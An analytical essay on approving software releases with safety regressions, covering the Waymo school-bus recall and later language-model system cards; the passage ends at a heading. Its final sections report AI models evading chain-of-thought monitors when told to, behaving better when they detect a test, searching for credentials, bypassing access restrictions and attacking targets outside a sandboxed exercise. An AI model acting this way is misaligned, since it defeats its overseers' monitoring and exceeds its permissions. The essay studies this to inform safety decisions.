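In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal agency approves a vehicle or a new version of its driving software before release, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards and order recalls.

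NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of documents on vehicle rules, lists an NHTSA presentation on plans to update the guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and on changes to systems already in service. NHTSA opened a year-long public consultation on July 31, 2026. In 2021, Waymo had proposed that regulators start by having manufacturers certify their own safety cases.

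States can add their own approvals. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan because it was expanding the conditions in which its cars operate. The commission can approve such a plan without deciding whether one software version is better than another.

Under type approval, by contrast, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. Under an amendment by the European Commission (2026), approval authorities or their technical services assess whether a driving system meets the technical specifications.

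The UN has drafted rules that would apply more widely. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers would have to submit a safety case, undergo an audit of their safety management and show that their system drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". According to March 2026 minutes in GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these documents and on monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests. A UN assessor from outside the company may therefore have to make the same kind of overall judgement as Waymo's board.

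A UN forum approved global rules for self-driving cars in June 2026 under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have joined, has no such arrangement (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The UN notified member countries on July 30 that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). Countries that adopt the 1998 version can apply it through either self-certification or national approval, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT. The United States could therefore adopt the technical rules and still leave approval to manufacturers.

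UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority before releasing it. Other updates can go out without a new approval, so much still depends on how well the manufacturer assesses its own changes.

AI makes this harder because retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations the developer did not mean to affect. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators oversee AI through companies' management processes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would save a lot of work, but it would also leave more decisions about individual regressions to developers.

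None of these approval systems automatically blocks a regression. The UN standard compares a system with a competent human driver, so a new release could be less safe than the current one and still meet the standard. The update would then be legal even though it increased the risk to existing passengers.

### Criticism of developer-run approval

In a talk, Koopman (2024) listed the lack of required independent technical oversight as one of the ethical problems with self-driving cars. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) suggests that regulators check whether a company's safety case has passed an audit by qualified independent auditors. The worry is that a company that profits from a release also chooses the targets, interprets the results and decides whether missing a target matters.

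Koopman and Widen also object to approving cars on the basis of a net reduction in harm. They want companies to meet several conditions, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, not driving negligently and conforming to industry safety standards. Favarò and colleagues cite an earlier version of Koopman and Widen's paper when they call the choice between overall outcomes and behaviour in particular events a false one, since Waymo uses both. That answers the objection that Waymo relies on one number. But Koopman and Widen require every condition to hold, while Waymo's board may accept a weak result on one criterion in light of the others.

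Waymo acknowledges a related criticism, that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that their system is safe. At Waymo, certified safety experts write the safety case separately from the staff who develop and run the evaluations, and another internal reviewer checks the work for bias. These precautions should catch some errors, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme over several months. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether employees followed the policies. They found that the programme met an international standard for assurance cases and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

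This independent scrutiny makes it more likely that Waymo follows its published procedure in practice. But the announcement describes an audit of how Waymo manages its safety case, and it reports no finding on whether the targets are strict enough or whether a particular release met them. An auditor could check both in confidence, then publish the number of missed targets and the board's reasons for accepting each miss. That would show how often Waymo lets good results on some criteria outweigh bad results on others, without revealing how its software works.

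## The proposal to accept self-driving cars that are safer than people on average

Koopman and Widen object to approving cars based on net harm, but they must answer a strong argument for doing so. If a new driving system cuts deaths from 100 to 80, 20 more people live, and every death is equally bad, whatever kind of crash causes it. Anyone who blocks the system because one kind of crash has become more common must therefore justify that decision to the 20 people the system would save.

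The proposal is an argument for adding up harms, so it doesn't support using averages such as the NAVSIM score, which mix harms with progress and comfort. A developer who wants to minimize total harm needs to estimate how many people each version would injure or kill, and a higher NAVSIM score doesn't provide that estimate.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled how delaying self-driving cars would affect road deaths over time in *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* (2017), a report for the US research organization RAND. They compared a policy that allows the cars to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The comparison covered 500 scenarios of how the cars are introduced, adopted and improved.

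In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions. At best, deaths were comparable, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that starting early could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the short term, starting early led to fewer deaths under nearly all conditions.

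Simple arithmetic, separate from RAND's model, helps explain numbers this large. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* gives a figure of 35,200 US road deaths in 2015. If self-driving cars did a quarter of all driving and were 10 percent safer than people, they would prevent 0.25 × 0.10 × 35,200 = 880 deaths a year. If they were 90 percent safer, they would prevent 7,920. Waiting a year would therefore lead to 880 more deaths if it only meant going without slightly safer cars for that year. It would lead to 7,920 more in total if it also meant that the cars became 90 percent safer a year later.

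Much of the harm from waiting therefore depends on whether cars improve faster once they are on the road. They plausibly do, because real traffic contains situations that developers don't think to test. But if developers could make the same progress with simulators and supervised test cars, waiting would do less harm.

The same numbers can also be used to argue for caution, even by someone who cares only about total deaths, because a failure that destroys public trust could delay safer cars. Suppose a terrible crash turned the public against cars that were only 10 percent safer, and this delayed the 90 percent stage by a year. Even if the existing cars stayed on the road, the delay would lead to 7,920 − 880 = 7,040 more deaths, as many as the 10 percent safer cars would prevent in eight years.

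A software update is also a different choice from the one Kalra and Groves modelled. They compared introducing self-driving cars with continued human driving over decades. A developer that rejects a candidate keeps using the current version, which may already be much safer than people. The developer may also be able to repair the candidate within weeks. The extra harm from delay is then the harm the current version does over those weeks minus the harm the candidate would have done. Developers should estimate this difference, but it could be tiny or even negative, and the figure of half a million lives is not an estimate of it.

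### Germany's positive balance of risks

*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister, proposes that the state license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving. The report calls this a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, risks that no available technology can remove are not a reason to keep the cars off the road. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarizes the finding more strongly, calling automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers.

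A rule that requires a better total for a licence still allows other requirements, but an imperative to deploy any system with a better total leaves very little room for them.

The commission did not consider only the total amount of harm. It put the protection of individuals ahead of other utilitarian considerations and opposed offsetting victims against one another in unavoidable accidents. It accepted general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but added that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. These last points are about how a car should behave in an emergency, so it is less clear how they apply to an update that slightly raises the risk to every pedestrian in a city.

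### When total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise

In an invented example, a city expects the following deaths each year with the incumbent and the candidate:

| | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 55 | −25 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The city accepts the candidate under a totals rule because 20 fewer people die, but rejects it under a group-by-group rule with zero tolerance because pedestrian deaths rise by a quarter. These figures are expected deaths, so the example leaves out the problem of measuring them. If they were counts from one year with each version, neither the fall in the total nor the rise in pedestrian deaths could be distinguished from chance.

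A defender of totals can point out that the candidate is better even for most people who walk, because most of them also travel by car. Suppose someone walks b times as much as the average person and travels by car a times as much, and that their risk is proportional to both. The change in their risk is then proportional to

5b − 25a

which is positive only if b is more than five times a. Someone who walks an average amount is worse off only if they travel by car less than a fifth as much as the average person. People who did not know how they would be travelling would choose the candidate.

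But some people do know. Many children, and adults who cannot drive or afford a taxi, walk a lot and seldom travel by car. They would face more danger for little or no benefit, without having been asked.

An expert group advising the European Commission took their side. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) recommends first that the vehicles reduce physical harm to people, and then that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers, face more risk than with conventional driving. If the incumbent in the invented example is human driving, the candidate fails this second condition despite the lower total. The report also suggests that cars may need to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. The European Transport Safety Council welcomed the report in *Ethics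 of automated vehicles* (2020) but wanted a stronger stance on the baseline of safety.

Koopman and Widen's condition against negligent driving is separate from their condition against shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A person who runs a red light and injures someone is liable, even if they have driven for years without an accident. On this view, a company should not be able to excuse its car's negligence by citing crashes its other cars avoided.

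A system can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. It could raise the risk to pedestrians without breaking any rule, for instance by driving more often on streets where many people walk. It could also drive negligently in one rare situation while the overall risk to every group fell. Checking the risk group by group would not reveal this negligence unless someone had defined a group for that situation.

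One good reply from people who count total harm is that choosing to keep the incumbent also leads to deaths. Suppose the developer could bring pedestrian deaths back down to 20 a year with three months' work. Holding the candidate back during that time would prevent about 1.25 pedestrian deaths but lead to about 6.25 more deaths among people in vehicles, so releasing it now and repairing it later would result in fewer deaths overall.

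That reply is persuasive if the repair will happen, but a developer has less reason to hurry once the candidate is in service. Setting a fixed deadline for the repair, and withdrawing the model if the developer misses it, would keep some of the pressure without the three-month delay.

Another reply is that categories are partly arbitrary. If a regulator divides people finely enough, almost every change makes some group worse off. A strict rule against this could also block changes that help vulnerable people. Harder braking, for example, might save many pedestrians but cause a few more rear-end crashes that injure passengers. A regulator can reduce this problem by naming a few groups in advance and giving each a tolerance, but it then has to decide whose added risk is tolerable.

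The argument from totals seems strongest when the only alternative is years of greater harm, but it is much weaker when the developer can soon remove the added risk and keep most of the gain.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without a driver to test these positions against injury data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles. It also describes an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent below the human benchmark and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below.

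*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Compared with the whole driving population, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with newer vehicles that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The second comparison partly answers a possible objection that the average human driver, often in an old car, is too easy to beat.

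The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Streetsblog USA (2026) described the result as an improvement on a human safety standard that is far too low.

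The average combines very different results from different cities. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* puts Waymo's crash rate below that of human drivers by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small.

Waymo's own figures cover about 271 million miles through June 2026, only 8 percent of them in Austin. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. Even if the true difference were somewhat smaller, a totals rule would clearly favour these cars over average human drivers.

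The expert group's rule would too, at least for the groups that Waymo reports. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes company figures to March 2026 that show 93 percent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians and 84 percent fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists. These figures don't show the invented city's problem, where the total was lower but more pedestrians died.

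But both rules, like the UN standard, use human driving as the baseline. Waymo's rate of pedestrian injury crashes is 93 percent below the human rate, so a new release could cause 14 times as many of these crashes as the current one and still be no worse than people. A developer whose system is already this much safer than people also needs to compare new releases with its current one.

### The release that made cars pass stopped school buses

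US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for buses and then drove past them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release.

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. It then sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The features predated this release, but the behaviour "only manifested" with it.

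The August release was worse than the one it replaced on behaviour that protects children. The recall report compares the two releases only on that behaviour, so it does not show whether the August release improved Waymo's average performance.

The overall crash record would not have revealed the problem, because Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour but no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites NHTSA's figure of 2 million miles a week for the fleet. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and finished replacing it on November 17, so the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in between, with about one citation per 1.5 million miles. The police miss many violations, but even ten times that rate would be too small to notice in an average over all driving. A developer would have had a better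 chance of finding the problem by scoring encounters with stopped school buses separately.

Waymo followed something close to the policy of releasing first and repairing later, though it did not know about the fault when it released the software. Its monitoring staff found the first known event on September 22, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report. On October 30, a Waymo committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages from November 5, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

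Meanwhile, the Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses in the new school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. That request is a kind of gate, limited to the hours when the failure could hurt children.

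Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updated software was better than human drivers around school buses. On December 2, the company's Safety Board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses and still decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo did not consider doing better than people sufficient, even when the comparison was about passing school buses.

### Violations after the repair

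The fix did not end the violations. On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus picking up students in Austin. The district had asked Waymo not to operate at that hour. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

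Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. Someone who defends judging self-driving cars by totals could reasonably cite this as evidence that people are bad at obeying the law, although one stop doesn't show how often they break it. The incident also shows the limits of testing software alone. The car had stopped correctly and moved off because of the remote worker's answer, so a benchmark that scored only the driving software could have given it full marks until the worker replied.

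In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents had occurred after the company said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

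The August release introduced the behaviour that led to Waymo's recall, but it cannot explain all the later incidents. One in January involved a remote worker's mistake, and NHTSA is still investigating what caused the violations after the repair.

### How regulators treated the overall record

The federal regulator NHTSA questioned Waymo about violations involving buses even though the company was already reporting 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. NPR noted that independent analyses supported Waymo's general claim to be safer than people. NHTSA still judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high", given its discussions with Waymo and the company's more than 100 million miles of driving.

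NHTSA also investigated a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2026). Opening the investigation did not mean that the agency had found Waymo at fault or rejected the company's claims about the average safety of its cars.

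The regulators' actions were also much narrower than a ban. Waymo kept carrying passengers during the school-bus investigations. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further and barred the company's cars from the state's freeways because several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed two more recalls, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One recall covered cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had caused no reported collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision and covered how the cars respond to people directing traffic.

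Restrictions like these keep most of the benefit if the cars are safer elsewhere, but they can still lead to deaths, because some passengers will make the same freeway trips in cars with human drivers. If Waymo's cars are safer than those drivers on freeways, even counting the risk from construction zones, the ban will increase total harm. The company again cited its overall record, but an average over all its driving cannot show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways.

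## Language models released with reported safety regressions

Developers usually release a language model with a report, called a model card or system card, that compares the new model with its predecessor. In 2026, Google and OpenAI both released models that did worse than their predecessors on some safety metric, according to the companies' own reports. The companies defend these releases by saying that the loss is mostly measurement error, that the violations are minor, or that other protections make up for it. Neither claims that better coding or reasoning outweighs weaker safety.

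### Losses in Google's Gemini cards

AiNews's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* describes an earlier case, from 2025, in which Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1 percent worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text safety. This metric measures how often written answers break Google's safety policies. On a similar test with images, the newer model did 9.6 percent worse. AiNews linked the declines to a tension between following instructions and enforcing policy.

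Google updated the same line of models three times between July and September 2026. The table gives the changes listed in Google DeepMind's model cards, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Lower is better in every row except tone.

| Change from the previous version, in points | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text violations | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
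| Multilingual violations | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image violations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needless refusals | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |
| Tone | −3.31 | −0.47 | +0.2 |

Version 3.7 was much more capable than 3.6. Its score rose from 48.6 to 65.3 percent on a test of long software projects and from 33.8 to 47.9 percent on a test of computer use. Averaging those two gains equally with the loss on text safety would give a net gain of almost 10 points and hide the loss.

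Google describes gains and losses of about the same size differently. In July, Google DeepMind wrote that version 3.6 "outperforms" its predecessor on multilingual safety, after violations fell by 5.45 points. In September, it wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", after violations rose by 5.4 points. The three changes together would put version 3.8 only half a point below version 3.5 on this metric. But Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results from different model cards are not directly comparable, so this total is unreliable, and outsiders can't use the cards to track small losses over successive releases.

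The cards give changes without the underlying rates. A rise of 5.4 points would mean more than six times as many violations if version 3.7 broke policy in 1 percent of multilingual tests, but less than a fifth more if it did so in 30 percent. The score is also an average over languages. With ten equally weighted languages, one could have worsened by 54 points while the other nine stayed the same.

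Some reported safety regressions are too small to matter much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that text safety got 0.10 percent worse, a change Google labelled "non-egregious". Some updates also improve safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that text violations fell by 3.1 percent.

### Whether noise or minor violations explain the losses

Google gives the same explanation in all three summer cards. It expects its automated scores to vary, so people review the answers that the grader flags. The reviewers found that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". The card for version 3.6 includes the sentence about losses even though none of that version's three violation scores got worse.

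Chance could plausibly explain the loss in version 3.7. If the older model breaks policy in 10 percent of tests, a rise of 1.17 points would be statistically significant only with about 5,300 prompts per model, while a rise of 5.4 points would need about 300. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the loss in version 3.8 unless the test was very small. Google discloses neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error.

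False positives are harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags. If the grader makes this mistake equally often with both models, the errors tend to make a real regression look smaller, as with the unreliable judges discussed earlier. False positives can explain a rise of 5.4 points only if the grader made more of them on the new model, which can happen if, for example, that model discusses sensitive subjects at greater length. Google could show that this happened by having people review flagged answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote which, and publishing the corrected rates.

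It is reasonable to consider how serious the violations are, since an insult and instructions for a weapon may both break policy, but only the instructions could lead to deaths. However, Google combines two very different findings in one phrase. The model is about as safe as before if nearly all the losses were false positives, but it breaks policy more often if nearly all were real but minor violations. "Overwhelmingly" also leaves room for some serious violations. In a test of 10,000 prompts, 5.4 points would be 540 extra flagged answers, and if 98 percent of them were harmless or minor, about 11 would still be serious.

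Specialists outside Google's model team tried to provoke harmful answers by hand. Their tests are better evidence than an automated score because people who search for serious failures are more likely to find them. Google DeepMind reports that the specialists found version 3.8 similar to or safer than version 3.7 on its content policies, and that wider testing raised no egregious concerns. However, the model card doesn't give the number of tests or the languages used, which matters because the reported loss was in languages other than English.

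### Fewer needless refusals

A model that refused every request would never give a dangerous answer, but it would be useless. It would turn away people asking which medicines are safe to combine or how to store bleach. A developer might therefore accept slightly more violations in return for far fewer needless refusals.

A drop in needless refusals cannot explain Google's safety losses in versions 3.7 and 3.8, because needless refusals increased in both. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports that text violations fell by 8.14 points while needless refusals rose slightly, which Google attributes to the model refusing more often on sensitive topics.

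The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show changes in both directions. The tests used prompts about severe harm, "dual-use" prompts whose answers could help or harm, and harmless prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Percentage of biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answer | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
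| Dual-use: safe answer | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Harmless: no needless refusal | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals fell from 8.3 to 1.1 percent, but unsafe answers rose by 1.5 points on both kinds of risky prompt. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose users ask 100,000 biology questions, of which 100 are about severe harm. At these rates, GPT-5.6 Sol would give 1.5 more unsafe answers to those 100 and refuse about 7,200 fewer harmless questions, or roughly 4,800 for each additional unsafe answer. That is a bargain if the unsafe answer repeats a textbook, and a terrible deal if it supplies the missing step for a biological weapon. (The real rates would differ, since developers choose difficult prompts for such tests.)

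GPT-6 Astra then did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures. Evidently, with more work on training, a developer could reduce needless refusals without making unsafe answers more common. So the trade-off between the two is a weak reason to accept worse results on severe prompts, unless the developer has tried to avoid them or delaying the release would itself do harm.

### Safeguards outside the model

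OpenAI published results for two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the same card. Both did worse than their predecessors on a test of cybersecurity requests in chat. The share of safe answers fell from 98.3 to 95.7 percent for Sol and from 98.6 to 95.1 percent for Luna. OpenAI calls these "modest regressions". The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.7 to 4.3 percent for Sol, or about two and a half times as many, and from 1.4 to 4.9 percent for Luna, or about three and a half times as many. The results table gives no margins of error.

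OpenAI's justification is that its tests cover the model alone, while in use other safeguards enforce the same limits. Those safeguards are a fair reason to care less about how reliably the model refuses, but a weaker reason to ignore a decline. If an external filter stops 95 percent of unsafe answers from either version of Sol, unsafe answers reach the user in 0.215 percent of these requests, up from 0.085 percent, or two and a half times as often. To keep the rate unchanged, the filter would have to miss only 2 percent of the new version's unsafe answers instead of 5.

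OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same set of safeguards as the models they replaced. Nothing in the appendix suggests that the safeguards outside the models became stronger as the models' own safety behavior became weaker. Those safeguards could still compensate if they are especially good at catching the additional unsafe answers, but OpenAI would have to show that.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models both before and after adding safety measures. In its small case study, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent on questions about dangerous chemistry. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, while o1 complied with fewer than 15 percent. A reviewer who knew only how capable the models were would have missed this difference in risk.

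The same comparison is partly reassuring because GPT-6 Sol was no better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On two tests of finding or exploiting software flaws, its best scores were 66.3 and 22.1 percent, compared with 79.1 and 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would get more answers from the new model, but those answers would probably be no more dangerous than the old model's. No figure is given for how many harmful answers reach users when every safeguard is running.

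### An average of safety tests can hide a weak result

A developer that keeps safety scores separate from capability scores can still miss a serious weakness if it averages several safety tests. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark averages five tests, including HarmBench, which measures whether models help with harmful requests, and tests of social bias and needless refusals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, listed the results as of November 3, 2025. The middle column is calculated from its figures.

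| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four tests | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Grok-4 averaged 0.84 across the five tests despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same average on the other four tests but very different scores on HarmBench. All six models scored at least 0.92 on each of those four tests, so the four mostly raise the average and do little to show which model is safer.

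The average ranked these models in nearly the same order as HarmBench, but it is a poor guide to how far apart their HarmBench scores are, and it could mislead a developer comparing two versions of one model. If a new version of Grok-4 had perfect scores on the other four tests, its HarmBench score could fall from 0.40 to 0.19 without lowering the average. Developers have since replaced many of the models in the table, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a current ranking.

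Total counts of misbehaviour can hide regressions in the same way. OpenAI simulated how its models would behave on coding tasks from its own staff, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. Less serious flags fell from 19.46 percent of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62 percent with GPT-6 Astra, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common. The total also fell with GPT-6 Sol, but flags for moving data to places it should not go increased.

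### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, as its most capable widely deployed model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time per task. Astra was also the first model OpenAI placed in its highest cybersecurity risk category, so undetected misbehaviour could do more damage than with earlier models.

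The regression was in OpenAI's ability to supervise the model. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to get around a security restriction. OpenAI calls the success of such checks monitorability, and reports a "substantial decrease" in it from earlier models. Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and contain less evidence of misbehaviour, and the model has more control over what it writes there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. They found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

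OpenAI says it was confident in releasing Astra because its tests showed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. This argument uses a gain on one safety metric to offset a loss on another, and it can be valid. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 times in 10,000 tasks and monitors catch 90 percent of the cases, so one goes unnoticed. If the next model misbehaves half as often, monitors can catch as few as 80 percent of the cases without letting more go unnoticed.

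There is substantial evidence that Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI used a monitor to identify these cases from the model's chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought had become less informative. Some of the apparent gain could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

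That seems unlikely, because Astra also did better on tests of its actions. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted an unauthorized shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. When the models met warnings or access restrictions during a task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Monitors given only actions and final answers also did better with Astra than with its predecessor, although monitors given everything generally did worse.

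A more serious problem is that Astra may behave better when it detects a test. Its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving those tasks out did not remove the improvement. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests for deception, found such mentions in 41.1 percent of its own samples at one setting. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

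The UK's AI Security Institute ran another outside test, in which Astra worked on simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, so the result can't support the claim that Astra is the better of the two. It does show that a rate of zero on OpenAI's planted shortcuts doesn't carry over to every similar situation, as OpenAI itself notes. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some of the "better aligned" behaviour may be a warning sign.

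OpenAI also added protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It now monitors all external and internal use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. The monitors read the model's actions as well as its reasoning, which made them much better at detecting sabotage in tests. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its internal systems and encrypted the model's files.

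Wider monitoring can more than make up for less sensitive monitoring. A monitor that covers all use and catches 70 percent of incidents will find more than one that covers half of use and catches 90 percent. This makes OpenAI's case stronger than its defence of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for which it kept the same safeguards. But wider monitoring after release does not restore the evidence that a readable chain of thought provides when the company is deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

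Some critics worried more about the example that Astra sets. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about its use of "looped Transformers", a design that lets a model process information repeatedly without writing out the steps. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but this does not address the concern about models that copy its design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

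### Whether the developers set limits in advance

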